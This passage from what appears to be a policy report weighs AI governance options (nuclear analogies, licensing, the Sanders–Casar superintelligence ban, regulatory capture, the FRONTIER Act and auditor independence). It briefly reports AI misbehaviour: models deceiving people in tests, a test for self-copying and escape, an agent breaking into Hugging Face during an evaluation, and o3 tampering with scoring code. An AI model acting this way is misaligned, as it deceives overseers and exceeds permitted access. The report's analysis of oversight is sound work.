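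Acheson's committee doubted that inspection could work without ownership, and the case of Iraq justified that doubt. But the small number of nuclear states suggests that inspection, combined with other pressures, has worked much better than the committee expected.

### How much the monopoly contributed

The American monopoly probably explains only a small part of this success. It did not stop the Soviet Union, Britain, France or China, which all had the bomb by 1964. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed for the UN talks might save a capable country up to a year in a five-year programme, and hardly anything in a slower one. That estimate did not cover production know-how or bomb design, which were worth more, but Soviet spies obtained some of these anyway. Secrecy even strengthened Britain's case for an independent bomb, because the 1946 Act ended its wartime cooperation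 with the United States.

State ownership is also a poor explanation for the slow spread of nuclear weapons, because the spread remained slow after Congress allowed private ownership of fissionable material in 1964. Other causes explain it better. Bomb material is hard to make, and large enrichment plants were expensive and hard to hide. American security guarantees gave West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb, and American pressure stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. The NPT let states give up the option of building a bomb with less worry that their neighbours would keep it.

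A better argument for the monopoly is that the United States for years supplied most of the enriched uranium on the non-communist market, so it could attach conditions to sales and give customers less reason to build their own plants. However, civil exports also spread knowledge and equipment. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The record therefore supports control over a scarce material much more strongly than it supports secrecy or state ownership of a whole field.

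### Does the comparison hold for AI?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that nuclear weapons are one narrow military technology, while AI is a general technology that is hard to detect. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI.

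Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences themselves. Five of them matter most for central control.

| | Nuclear technology in the 1940s | AI | What follows for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Rare material and large plants | Software that people can copy, and chips with many other uses | Guarding the inputs disrupts more of the economy |
| Developers | States | Mostly private firms | A monopoly has to displace or absorb them |
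| Civil value | Uncertain | Already large | Restrictions cost more |
| Evidence of danger | Two destroyed cities | Accident risks that can seem subtle or fantastic | Agreement on drastic steps is harder |
| Strategic value | Levels off once a state can strike back after any attack | No obvious plateau | Rivals have less reason to stop |

The difference that most weakens the comparison with nuclear material is that AI models can be copied. Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by weighing what remains, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Stolen plutonium can also make only a limited number of bombs, while a stolen model can run on as many machines as the thief can obtain. The chips used for training are more like fissionable material, and Hatz finds that several proposals treat them that way, although inspecting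 a data centre for forbidden work is a different task from weighing metal.

Ownership differs almost as much. By 1946 the government had already paid for the bomb plants, so Congress took very little from private investors. A Manhattan Project for AI would have to buy out, commandeer or hire companies that already hold the technology and serve millions of customers. The project might also leave fewer outsiders able to contradict the officials in charge. Nobody outside the secret nuclear programme could effectively challenge Groves on how long the monopoly would last. Today, experts at rival AI companies can dispute one another's claims, though they have commercial reasons to do so.

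In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe described AI as more public and widely held than nuclear technology. That difference has since narrowed, because most leading developers now keep their training code private. Much of the frontier research that a government might want to classify is therefore already secret.

The history is discouraging for an international AI monopoly. Hatz reports Boudreaux's argument that rivals will reject a plan that locks in one country's lead, and that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is only one case and that a single large shock could have changed the outcome. They mention a historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in 1945, his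 successors might have been more accommodating. They also find it remarkable that governments discussed giving up the bomb at all, so a drastic AI proposal might get a serious hearing after a disaster, even if it later failed.

Spying could also keep a closed project from winning a long lead to use for safety work. Hatz describes Toby Ord's conclusion from the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, its bomb laboratory, and that rivals would stay close behind. If Ord is right, a project that postponed safety research until it was nearly finished would have very little time left to do it.

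## Judging a licensing regime

Under a licensing regime, private companies can own a dangerous technology but need government permission to use it. Congress adopted this approach for nuclear power in 1954, and several proposals would do the same for frontier AI. An agency that can refuse licences has less power than one that owns the technology, but it still decides which companies may compete. Critics at both ends of the political spectrum expect licensing to benefit the largest AI companies.

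### What happens at each step

| Step | What the designer has to settle | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which models or firms need a licence | Developers train just below the line, or harmless projects fill the queue |
| Application | What developers hand over, and when | Files grow longer while reviewers learn little |
| Tests | Who runs them, and what counts as a pass | Developers in effect grade themselves |
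| Decision | Who decides, by what date, with what appeal | Newcomers wait longer than established firms |
| Conditions | Security, monitoring and limits on use | Conditions appear that have no link to safety |
| Revocation | When officials may withdraw a licence | Officials never do so, or threaten it in unrelated disputes |
| Penalties | Fines, closure or prison | Rich firms treat fines as a fee |

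A licensing regime can require a licence before training or before release. A licence to train can stop a dangerous model from being built, which matters if someone might steal it or if it might escape during testing. But officials then have to judge a system that nobody can test yet. A licence to release lets them test the finished model, though by then the developer's staff may have used it for months. Some proposals therefore require both.

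Testing is technically the weakest step in licensing. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one proves little, because users may later find a way to elicit an ability that the testers missed. Agencies also tend to rely on the expertise of the firms they regulate. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

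The rule for unanswered applications matters as much as the criteria for approval. If they count as refused, an understaffed agency effectively bans development, whereas automatic approval lets companies get licences by swamping the reviewers. Officials also have an incentive to refuse, since the public will blame them for approving a disaster but rarely notice a useful product they turned down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no construction of a new power reactor between 1978 and 2012. High costs and weak demand explain much of that gap, but slow and unpredictable licensing also raises costs. Someone who wants AI development to stop may regard such a record as a success, so the designer of a licensing regime should state whether it is meant to make development safe or rare.

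### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, brought the idea to wide attention in May 2023. He told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke the licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape. He said the rules should spare small start-ups. Microsoft endorsed licences for the most capable models later that month.

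In July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues made a fuller case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They gave three reasons why ordinary regulation might fail: dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models can spread quickly. They recommended safety standards, registration and reporting to show regulators what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards. One enforcement option was to require a licence to deploy a model, and perhaps to train one. Some of the group worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and they warned of regulatory capture in the paper.

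Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework that September, but Congress did not enact it. An independent body would have licensed developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and of AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The body could have audited companies, and its staff would have had to follow conflict-of-interest rules. The framework would also have let people harmed by AI sue.

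Hawley's later bill moved away from a general licence. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The text on congress.wiki defines deployment to include open-source release, so developers could not avoid the programme by publishing a model. Fines start at $1 million a day. At that minimum rate, a year of fines would total $365 million, which is more than seven times the revenue of a company that earns $50 million a year but about 0.5 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $70 billion.

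### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most far-reaching licensing bill came from opponents of the large AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House) on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban some systems, and pause others and then require licences for them.

The bill bans superintelligence, which it defines as a system that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from earlier that month, used a wider definition that included systems that only match humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That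 definition would have outlawed AGI, which the later one may allow.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Researchers have caught existing models deceiving people in tests. Read strictly, the ban might therefore cover products now on sale, depending largely on how officials measured each characteristic.

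The licence applies to "advanced" systems, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. All work on them would stop immediately and could resume when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. A board of scientific and technical experts would advise the department.

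The department's powers would go well beyond refusing permission. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that companies would have to give the department's secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The secretary could also adjust the threshold as the technology advances. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it.

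Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, compares this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Individual employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. These penalties would deter a company that could easily afford a fine. But officials might hesitate to dissolve a firm whose services millions of people use, and engineers who fear prosecution might keep quiet about mistakes, although the recklessness requirement reduces this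 second problem.

The condition that ends the pause is the part most open to political manipulation. A president hostile to the industry could prolong the pause by leaving posts vacant so that the department is never fully staffed. A friendly one could fill the posts quickly and issue weak rules. Congress could produce either result through the budget. A fixed end date, with interim rules that take effect if the department misses it, would give officeholders less discretion.

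The adjustable threshold has a better justification, because a fixed one would gradually let dangerous models through as algorithms improve. But a secretary who can lower the threshold at will could lower it just enough to catch a disfavoured company. A notice period, court review and published criteria based on what models can do would make such targeting harder while keeping the threshold adjustable.

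One department would hold the powers to write rules, inspect, approve and shut down, much as the old Atomic Energy Commission did. Unlike the commission, it would at least have no duty to promote the industry. But its secretary would be a cabinet member whom the president could dismiss. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework had called for an independent body.

The bill's effect on safety also depends on other countries. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. Until there was one, foreign developers could catch up while American developers were paused.

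Employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which also considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". After the November elections, Wilkins described the bill as gaining support among Democrats, though moderates were still uncommitted. It has not left committee and will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends. Sanders intends to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

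President Trump could veto a licensing bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. His administration has instead chosen voluntary review. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers may submit their most capable models for up to 30 days of government review before wider release. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) notes that the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

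### Why a licence might entrench the leaders

The economist George Stigler made the classic argument that regulation entrenches incumbents in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and designs it mainly for its own benefit. One of the most valuable favours a state can grant an industry is to keep new rivals out. Firms in a regulated industry are few and have a great deal at stake, so they can organize, hire lobbyists and follow every detail, while each member of the much larger public loses too little to bother.

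The Civil Aeronautics Board was one of his examples. From 1938 it decided which American airlines could fly which routes between states, and at what fares. The airlines already in business received their certificates almost automatically. Newcomers had to show that the public needed another carrier, and established airlines could argue at the hearings that it did not. Between 1950 and 1974 the Board received 79 applications to start a new major scheduled airline and approved none. Carriers that flew only within California were outside the Board's authority, and they charged much lower fares over similar distances. Congress ended the system in 1978, and the Board closed at the end of 1984.

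After the reform, the Federal Aviation Administration kept certifying aircraft and pilots for safety, new airlines entered the market, and fatal accident rates continued to fall. This history is strong evidence against letting an agency decide whether the market needs another supplier, but much weaker evidence against letting it judge whether a product is safe. An AI licensing law could forbid the agency to consider market need and deny competitors any formal part in one another's applications.

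Even a licensing test based only on safety can favour large firms, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose an application costs $10 million in staff, testing and legal work. That is 20 per cent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $50 million, and about 0.01 per cent for one that brings in $70 billion. Delay also favours large firms. A start-up that spends $3 million a month would spend $18 million during a six-month review, while an established company could keep selling the models it has already licensed.

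A size threshold removes most of the burden on newcomers. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, smaller companies pay nothing, and a company that has just crossed the line pays 2 per cent of its revenue. But the exemption is safe only if small companies cannot build dangerous models.

A compute threshold tracks the danger more closely but protects small companies less well. Suppose an H100 chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 operations then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million.

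| Trigger | Cost of compute for one run at the trigger | A $10 million application adds |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | about $14 million | about 70% |
| 10^26 operations | about $140 million | about 7% |

On the same assumptions, OpenAI could do the smaller run in about four hours with all the computing power Epoch AI attributes to it for December 2025. A start-up with a thousand rented chips would need more than nine months. The trigger in the Sanders–Casar bill would therefore reach some fairly small developers, and more of them each year as computing gets cheaper. A government that wants a trigger this low could run the tests at public expense, which would spare applicants much of the fixed cost.

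A pause on training larger models would itself affect competition. If existing models stay on the market, the leaders keep their customers and rivals lose their most direct way to catch up. Rivals could still improve smaller models, so the lead would not be permanent, but the length of the pause would partly determine which companies survived it.

### Two camps with opposite remedies

David Sacks, a critic from the right who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Analysts at the libertarian Cato Institute likewise object that permits favour companies that can afford them. They would rather apply existing law to specific harms.

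Progressive and antitrust writers also suspect the companies' motives, but they worry about the power those companies already have. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, made this point with Meredith Whittaker in a 2023 article, "Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech". Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, warned the same year that AI could lock in the dominance of large firms because they control the cloud services, computing power and data that others need. She said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

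In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues are more concerned with whether licensing can work. They argue that a rule, like an AI system, can miss its purpose. Government may lack the experts to judge applications, nobody has settled which tests a developer should have to pass, and one aim of regulation can undermine another. A strict licence, for instance, might improve safety but reduce competition.

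Both camps see a danger in letting companies write the rules for their own licences, but they disagree about nearly everything else. Sacks wants fewer rules and, above all, a single light federal standard in place of state laws. AI Now wants companies to have to prove their products safe, and has studied drug approval as a model. Antitrust writers would also block mergers or stop cloud companies from favouring their own AI products. Anyone who cites both camps against a licensing bill should therefore say what would replace it, since Sacks's camp would leave the current leaders alone and the other would regulate them more strictly.

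Each remedy has a weakness on safety. Deregulation relies on competition to discipline companies, but competition also gives them a reason to release models too early. Breaking up the leading companies would leave more developers able to cause a catastrophe, unless safety rules bound all of them. Antitrust action and licensing therefore work better together than either does alone, because antitrust limits a company's market share while licensing limits what any company in the market may do.

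### Pacing the frontier, or a cartel

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

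Coordinating the pace led to the accusation that the companies wanted a cartel, and to a dispute over whether the government should waive antitrust law for them. The accusation has a sound legal basis. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products fairly obviously restrains trade. Good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, because Congress had already decided that competition was desirable and the decision was not the competitors' to make.

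The companies have lawful alternatives. Each may slow down on its own, and together they may ask Congress for a rule that binds everyone. They could also seek an antitrust waiver. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence when they act under certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises, and officials used the Act to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

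Whether a waiver would serve safety or profit depends on its terms. An agreement limited to the size of training runs, or to tests required before release, is easier to defend than one that lets companies discuss prices, customers or wages. Officials should attend the meetings and publish a record. The waiver should expire unless somebody renews it, and smaller developers should have a way to object. Even an agreement with these limits would help the leading companies keep their positions, so a lasting slowdown should become a public rule backed by courts and legislators.

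A licensing agency could set the pace of AI progress without any private agreement. This answers the legal objection but not the economic one, because a public limit can protect incumbents just as a private one can. The difference is that outsiders can challenge a public limit in court or vote against the people who set it.

### What the companies lobbied for

Safety advocates reply that the companies' behaviour is inconsistent with the regulatory capture argument. If large AI companies expected safety rules to destroy their rivals, they would lobby for the rules. Their record is mixed, and they have mostly lobbied against specific bills.

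In 2023, when licensing was only an idea, OpenAI and Microsoft supported it. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a new agency at a hearing where IBM's representative opposed one, and Google told the government that it preferred existing regulators to a "Department of AI". *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had meanwhile lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act so that general-purpose systems would not automatically count as high-risk. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

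California's SB 1047 is the best single test of whether large AI companies support safety rules in order to burden smaller rivals. The 2024 bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, which exempted nearly all start-ups. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and undergo audits, and the state could have sued them, but they wouldn't have needed a licence. The bill would therefore have done little to help a company burden its smaller rivals. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators made many of them, concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

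The pattern continued in 2025. Large technology companies lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political committee with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict state rules.

This record is strong evidence against the claim that the industry as a whole invented AI risk to obtain regulation. It is weaker evidence about any one company. Anthropic supported more regulation than its rivals did, which is consistent with sincere concern and with a belief that it could comply more cheaply than they could. SB 1047 also shows how a supporter gains influence over the details. Legislators dropped a proposed new state agency, one of the changes Anthropic had requested.

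An industry that opposes a bill may still capture the agency it creates. Many American railway companies disliked the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887. Five years later, the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a client not to seek its abolition. He expected the Commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising mostly in name, and to adopt the railways' point of view as it grew older. An AI licensing law should therefore require the agency to publish each year how many newcomers it licensed, how long they waited compared with established companies, and how many of its senior staff came from or left for companies it regulates.

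## Judging transparency and audit laws as an alternative

A transparency law lets developers train and release models without permission, which removes the decision that makes a licensing agency worth capturing. Developers must still publish how they manage risk and report serious incidents. Stricter versions add outside auditors. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws of this kind, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would add licensed inspectors for the largest companies.

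### Enforcing a company's own rules

Most of these laws require the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, a document in which it explains which abilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if a model has one. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable. If a company writes that it will not release a model that gives real help with making a pathogen, and then releases one, the state can fine the company without proving that anybody was harmed.

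Regulators can act on a breach of the rules only after someone notices it. They learn of events such as the theft of a model's weights from incident reports. Whistleblower protection lets an engineer tell officials about a skipped test without losing their job, and auditors can search a company's records even if nobody complains. Publication also lets customers compare developers' frameworks, and lets a court hearing a later injury case compare what the company did with what it had promised.

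Punishing companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write vague ones. A developer that promises only to consider suitable safeguards can hardly break that promise. Officials can respond by setting minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but the more detailed those requirements are, the more power officials have to decide what counts as safe.

### The state laws and the EU's

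Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The newer law keeps the earlier bill's requirement for a published safety plan but drops its audit requirement. It protects employees whose work concerns serious safety risks, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report problems inside the company.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in 2026 to increase transparency and accountability in the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

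| Law | Who is covered | What developers disclose | Who checks | What officials can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Framework, a report with each new model, incidents within 15 days | State offices read the reports; no compulsory audit | Nothing in advance; fines up to $1 million per violation |
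| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Nothing in advance; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models; extra duties normally above 10^25 operations | Technical documents, a summary of training data, serious incidents | The developer, and the European Commission's AI Office | Sale of a model in the EU; fines up to 3% of world turnover |

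The EU's powers go well beyond transparency. Developers of the most capable models must reduce as well as describe "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to things like public health and safety. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, require changes, and restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. For a company with revenue of $70 billion, the maximum fine is $2.1 billion, whereas California's is $1 million per violation. The EU law therefore falls between an audit requirement and a licensing requirement. Developers don't need permission to release a model, but officials can take it off the market afterwards, which helps little if thousands of people have already downloaded its weights.

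### Two developers under the FRONTIER Act

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as H.R. 9925. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its three tiers are based on revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below.

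| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework; register; hire a compliance auditor every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed independent verification organization |

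An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that the government licenses to assess whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences and set minimum requirements for frameworks.

A start-up might have earned $10 million and spent $400 million on AI in three years, and just trained a model slightly above the threshold. By the day it releases the model, it would have to publish a report covering the model's intended uses, any restrictions and the results of any risk assessments made under its framework. But as a developer in the lowest tier, it doesn't need a framework, so it may have no such assessments to publish. It also wouldn't have to register, pay an auditor or wait for anybody before releasing the model.

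The exemption suits that start-up, but it could also cover a much bigger developer. A company reaches a higher tier only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that was funded by investors and used its models only internally could spend $15 billion and stay in the lowest tier, unless it had affiliates with enough revenue. It would have to report incidents but not undergo audits. Lawmakers could close this gap by placing any company with very high spending in a higher tier, whatever its revenue.

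A company that had earned $40 billion and spent $60 billion on AI over the same period would have a year from the law's enactment to register, publish its framework and hire a compliance auditor. The auditor would check whether the company had followed the framework, and could see unredacted records and question staff. The company could not make the auditor's pay depend on the result.

The IVO instead judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. It must report at least every six months, and it sends each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company can't hold back a bad one. The company has 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the IVO finds an imminent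 catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The IVO's cost-benefit test requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits, but with a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, has an expected loss of $50 billion. It could therefore pass, although many people would refuse such a gamble. A cap on the probability of disaster would be stricter and harder for a company to satisfy with optimistic sales forecasts.

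A company that denies its IVO access or misleads officials can face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The bill does not directly penalize a company for rejecting the IVO's advice, though the Under Secretary's rules must address when corrective action is mandatory. A company can also get around its own framework by loosening it and publishing its reasons up to 30 days later, by which time it may already have released a model that the old version would have blocked. Requiring notice before the change takes effect would fix this with little added burden.

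### How much less power it concentrates

The bill gives officials no general veto over new models, so a slow or hostile agency cannot shut out a newcomer by withholding approval. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor quoted in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), expects it to cover only a handful of companies. A firm that has just reached the large tier should be able to afford compliance. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, that would be about 3 per cent of its average yearly AI spending.

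The FRONTIER Act also gives officials less room to single out a developer they dislike than the Sanders–Casar bill, which would let a secretary adjust the compute threshold. The Under Secretary may only raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, so officials could not lower them to cover a small developer. The drawback is that if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

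Public reports also spread knowledge. They let academics and rival companies look for mistakes, whereas under a licence the main file may sit in one agency. But the FRONTIER Act would do little to check abuse by the government, the second danger this report considers. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and a developer may delay publication for a model that it supplies confidentially on national security grounds. The Under Secretary would know about such a model, but the public might not.

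The main argument against transparency laws is that they cannot reliably prevent a dangerous release, because the first public notice may come on the day the model comes out. The bill goes beyond transparency by including an emergency power to suspend a model temporarily, but somebody has to recognize the danger in time to use it.

In July 2026, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal OpenAI evaluation. A prompt report would not have stopped the breach, but it might have helped other potential victims protect themselves. Under the FRONTIER Act, the breach would probably count as a loss of control, which a developer must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, even if the model was only used internally. OpenAI could still dispute this, because the bill does not define "loss of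 control". The AI Kill Switch Act, a rival bill from Representative Ted Lieu, excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside such a test, with an unreleased model.

Employees could also give an early warning, but the bill does little to help them. It would let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident, so Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* slightly overstates the problem when it says that whistleblowers have no avenue for reporting violations. But an employee who saw the company ignore its framework before any incident would have no such channel, and the bill does not protect anyone against retaliation. An earlier draft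 from June included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### Who would audit, and for whom

Licensing auditors gives them some of the gatekeeping power. Very large developers would have to retain an IVO even if only two or three existed. A company that had just reached the top tier would have 90 days to find one, and it would be breaking the law if every IVO was too busy or unwilling to take it on. An IVO could also gain an informal veto, because investors and insurers might abandon a company after a bad report.

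The Under Secretary would in turn have influence over the IVOs, because applicants must propose their own tests and methods and the Under Secretary decides whether these are adequate. Officials could also keep the top tier from taking effect by not licensing an IVO. The duty to retain an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has capacity, and the bill sets no date for that licence. An administration friendly to the industry could find every applicant unsuitable. If Congress required assessments by a fixed date, with government testers as a fallback, officials could no longer block them by withholding licences.

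A shortage of auditors makes them hard to punish. Arthur Andersen, one of the five big accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, and regulators have since had to consider what would happen if another failed. The Under Secretary would face the same problem if there were only a few IVOs. The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified prove inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the fault and the company ignored its advice. This exception encourages IVOs to warn too much. IVOs would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, which removes one reason to be careful, though immunity may be the only way to get anyone to do the work.

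An IVO has a familiar conflict of interest, because the company it verifies chooses it and can replace it. If there were six very large developers, an IVO that offended one would lose a sixth of its possible customers.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked matters a great deal. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants that had to pay for pollution audits. Under the ordinary system, each plant hired its own auditor, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often higher. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of their measurements repeated.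 Later they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed, and measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI company's safeguards. Still, it is unusually direct evidence that the way auditors get their work affects what they report. The FRONTIER Act has a version of the experiment's repeated measurements, since the Under Secretary may order an extra assessment to check earlier findings. But it does not assign IVOs to companies or pay them from a common fund. Adding both would cost little, because a fee on the largest developers could finance the fund.

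Independence from customers is only part of the problem. METR, a non-profit that tests what frontier models can do, depends on companies for early access to their models, and its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its 2025 report on GPT-5 before publication. An evaluator in that position has a reason to avoid offending the companies whose models it tests.

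METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. It also publishes embarrassing findings, such as its June 2025 report that OpenAI's o3 model had repeatedly cheated on METR's tests, for instance by tampering with the code that scored its work. But a company can still withhold access next time, even from an evaluator that refuses fees. A legal right of access, which the FRONTIER Act would give to IVOs, protects independence better in this respect than a ban on payment.

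Staffing is harder to solve by statute, since most experts on frontier models come from the companies and some may want to go back. A strict rule against industry ties could leave an IVO without enough experts, while a loose one would let former colleagues assess each other. Waiting periods and public disclosure of conflicts of interest are a reasonable compromise. The bill also requires a yearly report to Congress on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. This should show early whether a few firms are taking over the market.

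### One overseer or many

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also shift power from the states to Washington. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, and it lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets of this restriction. State attorneys general could still receive reports and sue under the federal law, but states could not write stronger rules if the Under Secretary's were weak.

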